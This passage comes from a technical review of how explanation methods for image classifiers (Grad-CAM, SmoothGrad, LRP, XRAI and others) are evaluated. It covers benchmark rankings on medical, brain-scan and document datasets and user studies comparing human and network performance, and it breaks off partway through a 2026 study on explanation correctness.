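Kowsar and colleagues ran 11 methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets, using three networks: ResNet-50, ViT-Base and CLIP. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions instead of sorting them into classes, and only its image half took part in the test. In the benchmark's average ranks, 1 is the best possible value and 6 is the middle. The results for Grad-CAM were:

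| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2.67 | 2.17 | 6.17 |
| CT | 7.78 | 4.00 | 4.22 |
| Eye scans | 4.42 | 2.67 | 4.92 |
| Microscopy | 4.72 | 3.06 | 4.94 |
| Skin | 5.50 | 4.33 | 3.67 |
| Ultrasound | 4.83 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM ranks first on ImageNet but last on CT. On ViT-Base, it ranks first on four of the six kinds of image and first overall. On CLIP, occlusion ranks first overall and Grad-CAM second. SmoothGrad varies even more, ranking first overall on ResNet-50, seventh on CLIP and last on ViT-Base.

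The fall on CT is less clear than it looks. The benchmark's detailed scores give Grad-CAM an average rank of 4.50 on ImageNet with ResNet-50, not 2.67, and 8.11 on CT. They also show what the average combines:

| Grad-CAM's rank on ResNet-50 | ImageNet | CT set A | CT set C | CT set S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 1 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| Deletion | 11 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| PIC | 1 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
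| AIC | 1 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Infidelity | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 10 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 4.50 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 7.33 |

PIC and AIC restore the most relevant regions of a blurred picture. PIC should track the network's confidence and AIC whether its classification is correct, but their values are identical throughout the ResNet-50 results, so one measure counts twice. Grad-CAM's value on this measure is 0.500 with a standard deviation of 0.00 on nine of the ten medical datasets, so it was practically the same for every picture and can't have depended on the maps. Kowsar and colleagues warn about this for only two datasets, on which ResNet-50 put practically every picture into one class. Without PIC and AIC, Grad-CAM's average rank goes from 6.25 on ImageNet to 7.67 on CT, a much smaller fall than with them. The clearest remaining change is in insertion, where Grad-CAM ranks first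 on ImageNet and last on two of the three CT datasets.

Averaging the ranks of such different metrics also brings most methods close to the middle. If every metric ranked the 11 methods at random, the average ranks over three datasets would still vary, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{11^2-1}{12}\cdot\frac{2^2+4\cdot 1^2}{6^2\cdot 3}} \approx 0.86$$

The first fraction is the variance of a random rank. The second accounts for averaging over six metrics, two of them identical, and three datasets. The published average ranks for ResNet-50 on CT have a standard deviation of 0.81, no more than chance would produce. Even Grad-CAM's average rank of 7.78 is only about two standard deviations from the middle, and at least one of 11 random averages would be that far out about a third of the time. The individual scores may still contain real differences that cancel out in the average.

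Grad-CAM's lead on ViT-Base is much harder to attribute to chance. Its average on microscopy images, also over three datasets, is 3.06, more than three standard deviations better than the middle of the ranking. But the rest of the ranking hardly carries over. The rank correlation between ImageNet and CT is 0.20 on ViT-Base, −0.41 on ResNet-50 and −0.38 on CLIP. With 11 methods, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero.

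Kowsar and colleagues describe CLIP's backbone and ViT-Base as having the same structure, so they attribute the different order of methods on CLIP to its training. If the structures did match, this would be a rare comparison of training with architecture held constant. However, the software details list a ViT with 16-pixel patches for ImageNet, while CLIP's patches are 32 pixels wide. Grad-CAM therefore had a 14 × 14 grid on the ImageNet network and a 7 × 7 grid on CLIP, and this difference alone could change its rank.

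The images also differed in resolution. The standard medical images in this collection measure 28 × 28 pixels, and the benchmark enlarged all smaller images to 224 × 224. Enlarging adds no detail and makes neighbouring pixels nearly identical, so removing one takes away little information. Blurring also changes a smooth image less than a sharp one, which may be why there was so little for PIC to measure. These rankings may not apply to a hospital's full-resolution CT scans.

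### Brain scans with known targets

Disagreement between metrics matters less if researchers know which part of the picture a network must use. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, arranged this for about 45,000 brain scans without altering the scans themselves. They proceeded as follows:

1. Choose a measurement of one brain structure, such as the volume of the hippocampus.
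2. Use measurements of other structures to estimate the variation that the whole brain shares, for example because of head size or age.
3. Subtract that shared part and train a 3D version of ResNet-50 to predict what is left.
4. Remove the structure from the scans and check that the predictions fail. The share of variation that the network could predict fell to almost zero.

They counted a hit when the structure was among the three brain regions with the strongest values on the map. A false positive was a strong value more than 2 cm outside the structure. The table gives the shares of scans, with results for LRP under one of four sets of rules:

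| Target | Grad-CAM hits | SmoothGrad hits | LRP false positives | SmoothGrad false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caudate, volume | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
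| Putamen, brightness | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

SmoothGrad found every target almost every time. A fixed map could not have done this, because the target changed from one network to the next. Grad-CAM is unreliable but does not fail everywhere. Using features from an earlier group of layers raised its hit rate for the hippocampus from 0.06 to 0.65 but lowered it for the caudate from 0.84 to 0.08, so no single layer worked for all targets. In two surveys of medical imaging, brain researchers used Grad-CAM and related methods most often, followed by LRP.

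The false positives are less certain than the misses. Removing the hippocampus shows that the network needs it, but not that the network ignores everything else. Suppose the network can estimate hippocampal volume from the hippocampus and the shared part from the rest of the brain. The target is the difference between them, so a good network would use both. Without the hippocampus, it would have only the shared part, which is uncorrelated with the target, and its predictions would fail just as they did here. A correct map of such a network could highlight regions far from the hippocampus. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that features of this kind, called suppressor variables, can complicate explanations of real data. Testing whether the network still works with only the target structure visible would help show how many of LRP's false positives are real errors.

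The researchers then ran the same methods on ImageNet photographs with a 2D ResNet-50, and the order reversed. LRP and Grad-CAM placed a large share of their attribution inside the objects' outlines, and SmoothGrad did worse. Siegel and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between methods designed for photographs, which contain large objects with sharp edges, and brain scans, where the relevant differences are often small and gradual. This is plausible, but the tests also differed in other ways. The brain networks predicted a number, not a class, and the ImageNet test discarded negative attributions while the brain test took absolute values. The photographs also had a weaker standard of correctness, since only outlines were available. LRP's usual rules may suit classification better, because they suppress evidence that lowers the output, and that evidence matters when the output is a number.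 The simplest form of LRP, which is the same as gradient times input, did well on the brain scans.

Siegel and colleagues repeated the brain tests with a second architecture, a 3D DenseNet-121, and SmoothGrad again did well while LRP and Grad-CAM again did poorly. This is one of the clearer cases of a finding carrying over between architectures, perhaps because the differences between the methods were so large. Both networks were CNNs trained with the same procedure on the same collection of scans, so the result may not hold for transformers.

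Grad-CAM compares well with other attribution methods on some medical images. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with radiologists at locating signs of disease on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, although all of them were significantly worse than the radiologists. Its gap with the radiologists was largest for small findings with complex shapes, which fits its coarse grid. Medical imaging is therefore too broad a category for choosing a method, and the size of the finding may be a better guide.

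### Documents that combine text and images

Results from photographs and scans might not apply at all to networks that take text as input. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on documents such as forms, receipts and reports, using eight datasets, 17 metrics and three tasks: classifying a document, labelling each of its words, and answering a question about it. Two of the four networks, BERT and RoBERTa, use only the words and their order. LiLT also uses the layout, and LayoutLMv3 uses the text, the layout and the page image.

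Occlusion, which hides a few words or a patch of the page at a time, ranked best overall. Raw attention weights and Integrated Gradients were the next most consistent methods, and the simplest gradient methods ranked low on most metrics. The order was similar for all three tasks, and the rankings average over every combination of dataset and network. This is weaker evidence that results carry over than it seems, because many of the differences between methods, and almost all of them on some metrics, were not statistically significant.

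Saifullah and colleagues also found that several faithfulness metrics agreed well with one another, unlike in the image benchmark by Klein and colleagues. One reason may be that they first summed every method's attributions over the same words and patches. This removes much of the difference between coarse and fine maps, which affects many results on photographs. They found two metrics unreliable: monotonicity, which was usually zero, and infidelity, which gave nearly the same value for every method. Infidelity is also one of the six metrics that Kowsar and colleagues averaged. Its values for ResNet-50 on ImageNet range only from 0.075 to 0.090, but ranking the methods turns these small gaps into differences of whole ranks.

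Occlusion had an advantage in this comparison because most of the faithfulness metrics also hide parts of the input. Saifullah and colleagues even used the same replacement values for the methods and the metrics. They chose the values that reduced each network's accuracy least, reasoning that a larger drop probably comes from unfamiliar inputs. But a smaller drop could also mean that the replacement removed less information.

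The three best methods still differed in which inputs they identified as most important. When LayoutLMv3 classified scanned pages, up to 80% of the features ranked most important by raw attention came from the image. Occlusion also gave the image the most weight, with moderate weight on text and layout, while Integrated Gradients gave the most weight to text. Someone deciding whether the network needs the page image would therefore get a different answer depending on the method.

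The results for BERT and RoBERTa extend the evidence to networks that process only text. But the main rankings average over all four networks, so they can't show whether the best method for BERT is also the best for RoBERTa. All four networks are transformers that label or classify existing text, so the rankings may not apply to language models that generate text.

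## People and a network classifying the same image segments

The comparisons between datasets relied on automated scores, which don't measure whether people would find the same maps useful. Müller and colleagues showed people and a network only the part of each picture that an explanation marked as most important, and compared how well each could classify it. The study first appeared in 2023, and a journal published a revised version in 2024. It varies the explanation method, the type of picture and the user together, which few studies do.

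### Sixty scenes with 95% hidden

The pictures came from Places365, a collection of about 1.8 million scenes in 365 classes. Müller and colleagues chose 60 of them, 20 for each of three types, and each type consisted of two similar classes:

- Objects were lighthouses and windmills, where a single thing defines the class.
- Indoor scenes were offices and dining rooms. All of them contain tables and chairs, so the class depends on how objects combine.
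- Landscapes were deserts and wheat fields, where large uniform areas may all be equally informative.

Only 5% of each picture was visible, in one or several pieces, and the rest was black. Four sources each selected their own 5% of each picture, which gave 240 segments.

Two of the segments for each picture came from people. They were taken from an earlier experiment, *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023), in which 25 people classified the intact pictures by pressing one of six keys. In one round, the participants deliberately looked at the areas that mattered for their decision. The researchers spread each fixation over a small circle, weighted it by its duration, and added up the fixations of all participants. In another round, the participants drew a polygon around the most relevant area, and the researchers counted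 how many polygons covered each pixel. The gaze segment and the drawing segment were each the 5% of the picture with the highest totals.

The other two sources were Grad-CAM and XRAI. Both explained a ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, which the researchers had trained on Places365.

### How Grad-CAM and XRAI select their 5%

Grad-CAM's map comes from a coarse grid and varies smoothly, so its top 5% tends to be a rounded patch around the peak. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) observed in *XRAI* that Grad-CAM usually highlights one spot, which expands as the visible area grows. In a picture with several objects, that spot can fall between them.

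XRAI, the method they introduced, builds its map from regions instead:

1. Divide the picture into regions of similar colour, six times over, with settings from fine to coarse. Widen each region by five pixels so that it includes its own edges.
2. Compute Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and with a white one, and combine the two. With only a black baseline, black pixels would always get zero attribution, because the method multiplies by the distance from the baseline.
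3. Add the region $s$ with the highest average attribution over the pixels it would newly uncover. If $M$ is the area already uncovered and $A_i$ the attribution of pixel $i$, this average is

$$g_s = \frac{\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i}{|s \setminus M|}$$

4. Repeat until the regions cover the picture.

XRAI uncovers regions in order of their average attribution per pixel, so a small region can come before a larger one that contributes more overall. For example, a region of 500 pixels with a total attribution of 10 averages 0.02, so it comes before a region of 5,000 pixels with a total of 50, which averages 0.01. With a limit of 5%, this rule can favour small things with sharp edges.

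Kapishnikov and colleagues report that XRAI beat the other methods they tested, but its lead over Grad-CAM depends on the metric. When they restored regions of a blurred picture for ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher on confidence (0.760 against 0.749), and the two were almost equal on accuracy (0.727 and 0.728). On Inception, another CNN, XRAI led on both by less than 0.02. XRAI was clearly ahead only at matching the outlines of objects, scoring 0.836 to Grad-CAM's 0.742 on the main measure. All the pictures came from ImageNet, where most images show a single object.

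### Three experiments with people

In the first experiment, 24 participants saw a class name, such as "desert", for one second, followed by a segment. They pressed one of two keys, as quickly and accurately as they could, to indicate whether the segment belonged to that class. The name was right half the time, so guessing would give 50% errors. Each participant judged all 240 segments in four blocks, one for each source, and did not know that some of the segments came from people.

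In the first experiment, a wrong name could be any of the other five classes, which made many trials too easy. Someone who saw a dark square could reject "lighthouse" without recognising it as a computer screen. The second experiment, with 24 new participants, therefore always used the similar class as the wrong name, for example "windmill" for a lighthouse. In a third experiment, 32 participants from the earlier experiments rated from 1 to 10 how well each segment showed its class.

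| Pictures | Source of segment | Errors, experiment 1 | Errors, experiment 2 | Response time, experiment 2 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Gaze | 3.1% | 4.0% | 900 ms | 9.4 |
| Objects | Drawing | 4.2% | 4.2% | 828 ms | 9.7 |
| Objects | Grad-CAM | 11.9% | 15.0% | 1,059 ms | 6.7 |
| Objects | XRAI | 9.2% | 7.5% | 947 ms | 8.6 |
| Indoor scenes | Gaze | 4.9% | 6.2% | 1,026 ms | 7.0 |
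| Indoor scenes | Drawing | 4.9% | 9.0% | 995 ms | 6.8 |
| Indoor scenes | Grad-CAM | 5.4% | 6.0% | 976 ms | 7.2 |
| Indoor scenes | XRAI | 12.5% | 16.2% | 1,292 ms | 4.5 |
| Landscapes | Gaze | 10.0% | 12.9% | 1,014 ms | 7.2 |
| Landscapes | Drawing | 12.1% | 10.4% | 947 ms | 7.0 |
| Landscapes | Grad-CAM | 11.3% | 15.0% | 1,002 ms | 7.0 |
| Landscapes | XRAI | 17.9% | 19.4% | 1,088 ms | 5.7 |

Averaged over the three types of picture, people's error rates in the second experiment were 12.0% with Grad-CAM and 14.4% with XRAI, which is not a significant difference. But the effect of the method depended strongly on the type of picture. Grad-CAM led to 7.5 percentage points more errors than XRAI on objects and 10.2 points fewer on indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms). Response times and ratings also favoured XRAI for objects and Grad-CAM for indoor scenes. For landscapes, people made fewer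 errors with Grad-CAM in both experiments, but the difference was significant only in the first. Testing only objects or only indoor scenes would therefore have led to opposite conclusions about which method is better.

Müller and colleagues inspected the segments to explain their results. In dining rooms, Grad-CAM tended to select the dishes on the table, which make the room easy to recognize. XRAI tended to select uniform areas with clear edges, such as chair seats, table legs and windows. In offices, it often selected the computer screen, which looks like a dark square and is hard to identify without its surroundings. For lighthouses and windmills, Grad-CAM often showed the lower part of the building and left the more distinctive top hidden. These explanations are plausible and fit how the two methods work, but nobody has tested them separately.

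The object result may reflect the choice of lighthouses and windmills as much as it reflects objects in general. Both are tall buildings that differ mainly at the top, so a map that sits too low is more harmful than it would be for most objects. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM might do better on objects whose parts are all equally informative. Their significance tests treat the participants as a sample but the pictures as fixed, so a significant result means that new participants would probably show the same difference on these 60 pictures, not that it would appear on new pictures. Individual pictures can affect the results, since only two of the 20 object pictures were responsible for XRAI doing worse than the human segments.

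The experiments also can't show whether attribution maps help people, because there was no condition without explanations. Müller and colleagues point out that such a condition would have shown the whole picture, which is easier to classify than any segment. A randomly chosen 5% of the picture would have been a more useful comparison, especially for landscapes, where almost any patch of sand might have been enough to recognise a desert.

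### The same segments for the network

Müller and colleagues then gave the 240 masked pictures to the ResNet-152 that Grad-CAM and XRAI had explained. This amounts to one step of an insertion test, with the hidden areas black instead of blurred. Top-5 accuracy counts a picture as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Random guessing among the 365 classes would score about 0.01.

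| Source of segment | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| XRAI | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gaze | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The network did best with the drawings, although the researchers had expected it to do better with the segments that explained its own decisions than with the human ones. For objects, the average probability it gave the true class was 0.24 with drawings, 0.16 with XRAI, and 0.05 with each of gaze and Grad-CAM.

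People and the network both did better with XRAI on objects and with Grad-CAM on landscapes. Müller and colleagues conclude that the two largely agree about attribution methods, but the network's results are weak evidence for this. Of the 20 pictures of each type, the network classified ten objects correctly with XRAI and six with Grad-CAM (0.50 against 0.30), and three landscapes with Grad-CAM and none with XRAI (0.15 against 0). A sign test of these differences uses only the pictures that the network got right with one method and wrong with the other. The published totals don't show which pictures these were, but even the most favourable case gives p = 0.125 for objects and p = 0.25 for landscapes, so either difference could easily be due to chance.

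For indoor scenes, where people preferred Grad-CAM most clearly, the network recognised none of the 5% segments from any source, so agreement could not be measured. Müller and colleagues then enlarged the visible area in steps of 5%, up to half the picture. XRAI overtook all the other sources at about 25%, and its top-5 accuracy reached 0.9 once more than 30% of the picture was visible. The network's ranking was then the opposite of the people's. But people saw only the 5% segments, and they might also prefer XRAI if its segments showed a whole desk instead of a screen. These results do not support the abstract, which lists indoor scenes among the cases where people and the network agreed.

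The effect of segment size also depended on the type of picture. On indoor scenes and landscapes, the network generally improved as more of the picture became visible. On objects, it got worse with XRAI and drawings and stayed poor with Grad-CAM. The gaze curves are harder to interpret because participants had looked at so little of the object pictures that only 5 of the 20 had a gaze segment of 10%.

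People also answered yes or no to a suggested class, while the network had to pick the right class from 365. People saw images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, whereas the network's input is 224 × 224, so each segment had about 21 times as many pixels for a person. The zeros for indoor scenes may partly reflect the network's harder task. A simple remedy would be to check whether the network scores "office" higher than "dining room" for an office segment, and the reverse for a dining room segment. Guessing would then give 50%, as it does for people, and even very low probabilities would be informative.

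### Gaze against drawing

People and the network differ most clearly on the two human sources, gaze and drawings. In the second experiment, people's error rate on objects was 4.0% with gaze segments and 4.2% with drawings. The network recognised 7 of the 20 pictures from gaze segments and 16 from drawings. This difference is significant (p < 0.05) regardless of which pictures it recognised from each source, but it applies only to lighthouses and windmills.

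If we rank the four sources on objects by the network's accuracy and by people's errors, Spearman's correlation between the rankings is 0.4. With response times or ratings instead of errors, it is 0.8, because people were slightly faster with drawings than with gaze and rated them slightly higher. Four sources are too few for either correlation to mean much, but gaze is the only source whose rank ever differs by more than one place between the network and people.

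Müller and colleagues suggest that the gaze segments were hard for the network to classify because of their form, which is often several separate blobs with sharp edges. In a related study, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested how well 50 people and over 1,000 models recognised objects from fragments of their contours. People did well even with few fragments, while most models scored barely above chance. Only models trained on around five billion images came close to human performance, whereas ResNet-152 was trained on fewer than two million. This evidence is indirect, because the test used pieces of outline rather than patches of a photograph.

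But fragmentation doesn't explain why the gap between gaze and drawing was largest on objects, since the gaze segments were most scattered on indoor scenes and landscapes. For objects, Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues found that gaze was concentrated and that the two kinds of segment shared 60% of their visible area. Either the other 40% was decisive or the shape of the visible area mattered.

The shape of a segment could affect the network's accuracy because the black mask around it makes its outline visible. Some participants traced the object carefully, down to the individual blades of a windmill, so a drawing segment can follow part of the object's outline. XRAI's regions also follow edges, whereas gaze and Grad-CAM produce rounded patches. On objects, the network was most accurate with drawing segments, followed by XRAI, gaze and Grad-CAM, which is roughly the order of how closely the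 segments follow outlines. An effect of shape would also explain why accuracy fell when the drawing and XRAI segments grew beyond the object. Tests that remove pixels and retrain the network have the same problem, because the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. Filling each segment with plain grey and checking whether the network still recognises the object would test this explanation.

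If the shape does help, the network's success with drawings is weak evidence that people are better than Grad-CAM at identifying which parts of a picture the network used. The black mask is a problem even without this effect, because blacking out pixels can bias the results of such tests (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*). Müller and colleagues propose darkening the less important areas gradually instead of cutting them off, which would remove the sharp edges. If the network then did as well with gaze as with drawings, its earlier difficulty with gaze would have come from how the segments were masked, not from which parts of the image they showed.

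### One network and two methods

All the segments from attribution methods come from one ResNet-152, which also classified them. Müller and colleagues say they cannot make claims about other networks or methods. They found that the attribution method makes a large difference, and write, "We assume that the same will be true for the DNN architecture." They did not test this assumption, and leave it to future studies to compare human and automated measures across networks, methods, datasets and tasks.

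There is some evidence for their assumption in a smaller study of the same two methods. Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023), in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, applied Grad-CAM and XRAI to four networks and 100 ImageNet pictures. They measured the overlap between each map and the area that people had marked as important, dividing the area in both by the area in either:

| Network | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|
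| Swin (transformer) | 0.264 | 0.079 |
| CaiT (transformer) | 0.101 | 0.082 |
| ResNet-101 (CNN) | 0.216 | 0.197 |
| EfficientNet-B6 (CNN) | 0.189 | 0.221 |

The areas XRAI highlights for either CNN overlap with the human areas more than twice as much as those it highlights for either transformer. Morrison and colleagues report the opposite pattern for Grad-CAM, but their figures support this only for Swin. With Grad-CAM, CaiT has the lowest overlap, and the two transformers average 0.18 against 0.20 for the CNNs.

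EfficientNet-B6 is the only network on which XRAI overlaps more than Grad-CAM with the areas people marked. Morrison and colleagues tested the differences between networks for each method, but not between methods on each network, so XRAI's small lead could be chance. Grad-CAM's lead on Swin is much larger. This suggests that XRAI's advantage on objects, which Müller and colleagues found with a ResNet, might disappear with a Swin. That is only an inference, because overlap doesn't measure whether people can recognise the object. On ResNet-101, for example, Grad-CAM has slightly more overlap than XRAI, although people in the segment experiments recognised objects better with XRAI.

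Repeating the segment task on a transformer would test the inference directly. It could also avoid some of the problems with black masks, because researchers can leave the hidden patches out of a transformer's input. Jain and colleagues found that this makes such tests more reliable. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues chose a ResNet partly because they thought transformers still lacked support for explanation methods.

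## Whether automated scores predict how explanations serve people

People might use an explanation for tasks other than naming what an image segment shows. A method can help with one task and be useless for another, so whether an automated score predicts the benefit to people depends partly on which benefit a study measures.

### Four kinds of human measure

Most studies use one or more of these measures:

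- Ratings record what people think of an explanation, for instance whether they find it satisfying or believe they understand it.
- Classification tasks measure how well people recognise what a picture shows, either from the parts an explanation reveals or with a map beside the whole picture.
- Prediction tasks, which researchers also call forward simulation, measure how well people predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right.
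- Detection tasks measure whether people notice that the model is wrong or relies on something it shouldn't, such as the background.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) used a typical prediction task, in which 64 people predicted whether a VGG-16 would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, they could study 12 similar ones and the network's results on them. With LRP maps beside these examples, people predicted correctly in 60.7% of cases, compared with 55.1% without maps (p = 0.045). Guessing would give about 50%.

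The same map can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a network tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, so a faithful map highlights the snow. Someone who sees only the highlighted area can't name the animal, so the map doesn't help them classify the image. But someone predicting the network's answer can learn from the map to look for snow, and may also notice that the network is biased.

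### What 68 user studies found

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies, from 52 publications, of how attribution maps affect people's performance with images. Müller, who also led the segment experiments, left out ratings. Of the 68 studies, 47 had a comparison condition without explanations. Maps improved performance in 55.3% of these, made no difference in 70.2% and reduced it in 29.8%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one study can report different results for different conditions. They are only a rough guide, because a single exception counts as much as a consistent effect and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of performance.

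Whether maps helped people depended most on the task. They often helped when people had to understand the model, and most consistently when they had to find a bias. They rarely helped people classify pictures of everyday objects or experts classify medical scans. The clearest exception was that maps shown to novices during training helped them learn to tell similar categories apart. Müller argues that a map shows which part of an image the model uses but not what it detects there, so it helps only when people need to know the location.

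In tasks about the model, maps mostly helped when the model's prediction was wrong, whereas in tasks about the picture they helped only when the prediction was right. One risk is that maps can make people accept a wrong prediction.

The choice of attribution method did not always affect people's performance. Of the 38 studies that used several versions of attribution maps, 47.4% found a difference, 23.7% found none, and the rest did not compare them. Differences were clearest when people saw only the selected parts of a picture, as in the segment experiments. But in a study where people guessed ages from photographs, deliberately distorted maps did no more harm than normal ones. Automated scores can't predict performance in a task where the map's quality has no effect. A better map can even be a disadvantage. Maehigashi and colleagues found that well-placed maps led people to agree with the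 model whether or not it was correct.

There is much less evidence on whether the type of picture matters. Maps seem most useful when a single object defines the class and the features that separate it from similar classes look clearly different. Only 14 of the 68 studies compared human performance with automated metrics. Müller concludes that the two typically diverge, but the studies behind this conclusion compared different things.

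### Faithfulness scores and human performance

The largest of these studies, *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021), recruited about 3,200 crowd workers. Workers saw 5% of a picture, then gradually more, until they picked the right class from a short list. The pixels appeared either in order of their importance on an attribution map for ResNet-50 or in random order. The study tested four attribution methods and the random order on 300 photographs of food and 950 of animals, with ten judgements for each combination of picture and method.

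A method scored well if people recognised the picture early. Grad-CAM came first on both datasets and guided backpropagation second. SmoothGrad was third on food and the plain gradient third on animals. Lu and colleagues also ran four automated tests. The table gives Spearman's correlation between each test's ranking of the four methods and the crowd's, calculated from the published scores:

| Automated test | Food | Animals |
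|---|---|---|
| Keep only the top pixels in the test pictures | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Keep only the top pixels in the training pictures, then retrain | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Remove the top pixels from the training pictures, then retrain | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Remove the top pixels from the test pictures | −0.2 | −0.4 |

One in six random rankings of four methods would reach 0.8, so none of the positive values is strong evidence of agreement. Still, in the test that agrees most consistently with people, the network does nearly the same task as the crowd. Ordinary deletion agrees least. It ranked Grad-CAM last of the four methods and, on food images, below even a random order. Deletion tends to favour scattered maps, but people recognise a connected patch more easily than scattered dots.

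Lu and colleagues treat the crowd's ranking as the ground truth for judging automated tests. This is a reasonable standard for how quickly people can recognise a picture, but a method that always revealed the most recognisable object first would do well even if the network had ignored that object. The crowd's ranking would have been the same with one judgement per map instead of ten, so tests of this kind need not be expensive.

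Prediction tasks depend more directly on what the network does. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, collected data from 1,150 people, of whom 723 passed the quality checks. Each person studied 15 pictures together with the network's predictions, in three sessions of five. Some groups also saw attribution maps. After each session, people predicted the network's output for seven new pictures without maps, so a map could help only if they had learned something general from it. Utility is the accuracy of a group that had seen maps divided by the accuracy of the group that had not:

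$$\text{Utility} = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without maps})}$$

After the third session, for example, people trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted a biased husky-or-wolf classifier 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% without maps, a utility of 1.34. The other tasks involved two plant families with similar leaves, and two species of fox that the network often confused. Combined over the three sessions, the results were as follows, with bold marking a significant improvement over no map:

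| Map shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly in two tasks. The rank correlation between the six methods' utilities for huskies and for leaves is −0.13, so a method's rank in one task did not predict its rank in the other. The network, the pictures and the kind of problem all changed between tasks, and any of these changes could explain the difference in rankings.

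Colin and colleagues then compared utility with deletion scores and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful on the husky and leaf tasks. The comparison has only 18 data points (six methods on three tasks), and it pools deletion scores from different networks, which can differ just because some networks are more confident than others. The result is good evidence against using deletion scores to choose a method for people, but weaker evidence that faithfulness itself fails to predict usefulness, because deletion measures faithfulness poorly.

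None of the methods helped in the fox task. Colin and colleagues suspected that the highlighted regions of the two species looked too similar. A map might show that the network uses the ears, for example, but not which ear shape it associates with which fox. They estimated this similarity between the two classes in each task, and utility was clearly lower where it was high. This fits Müller's distinction between where and what, but three pairs of classes are too few to establish a rule.

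### Localisation scores and human performance

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested localisation instead. They showed 320 lay people photographs with ResNet-34's top label and its confidence, and asked whether each label was right. Some groups also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small area that keeps the class score high. Another group saw a map from a separate network that marks the most noticeable object without using the classifier. The last group saw three similar training pictures of the predicted class. Some photographs had been altered slightly to make ResNet-34 mislabel them.

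| Shown besides label and confidence | Correct, ImageNet | Correct, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation. The map with no connection to the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM on both datasets, so performance in this task is weak evidence of whether an explanation is faithful. Similar pictures worked best on ImageNet but hurt performance on dog breeds, perhaps because lay people can't tell some breeds apart even with examples. In a small test on ImageNet, six machine-learning researchers also did better with similar pictures (76.7%) than five others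 did with Grad-CAM (68.0%).

Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether people judged a picture more accurately when its map located the object better. Across three localisation scores, the highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation, all correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. On average, only about two people judged each combination of picture and explanation, so the accuracy for a single picture was often 0, 50 or 100%. This noise lowers correlations. The analysis also covered only pictures that the network had classified correctly, for which "yes" was always the right answer. It compared pictures within a method, so it can't show whether a method with better average localisation would help people more.

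### Changing only the correctness

Comparing attribution methods can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because their maps also differ in coarseness, clutter and the shape of the highlighted area. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed these differences by making their own explanations. Each curve in their study was a random walk of 200 points with a small peak or valley added. A simulated AI classified the curve by which of the two had been added. The random walk also had peaks and valleys, so people could hardly tell which one had been added without a coloured band marking it.

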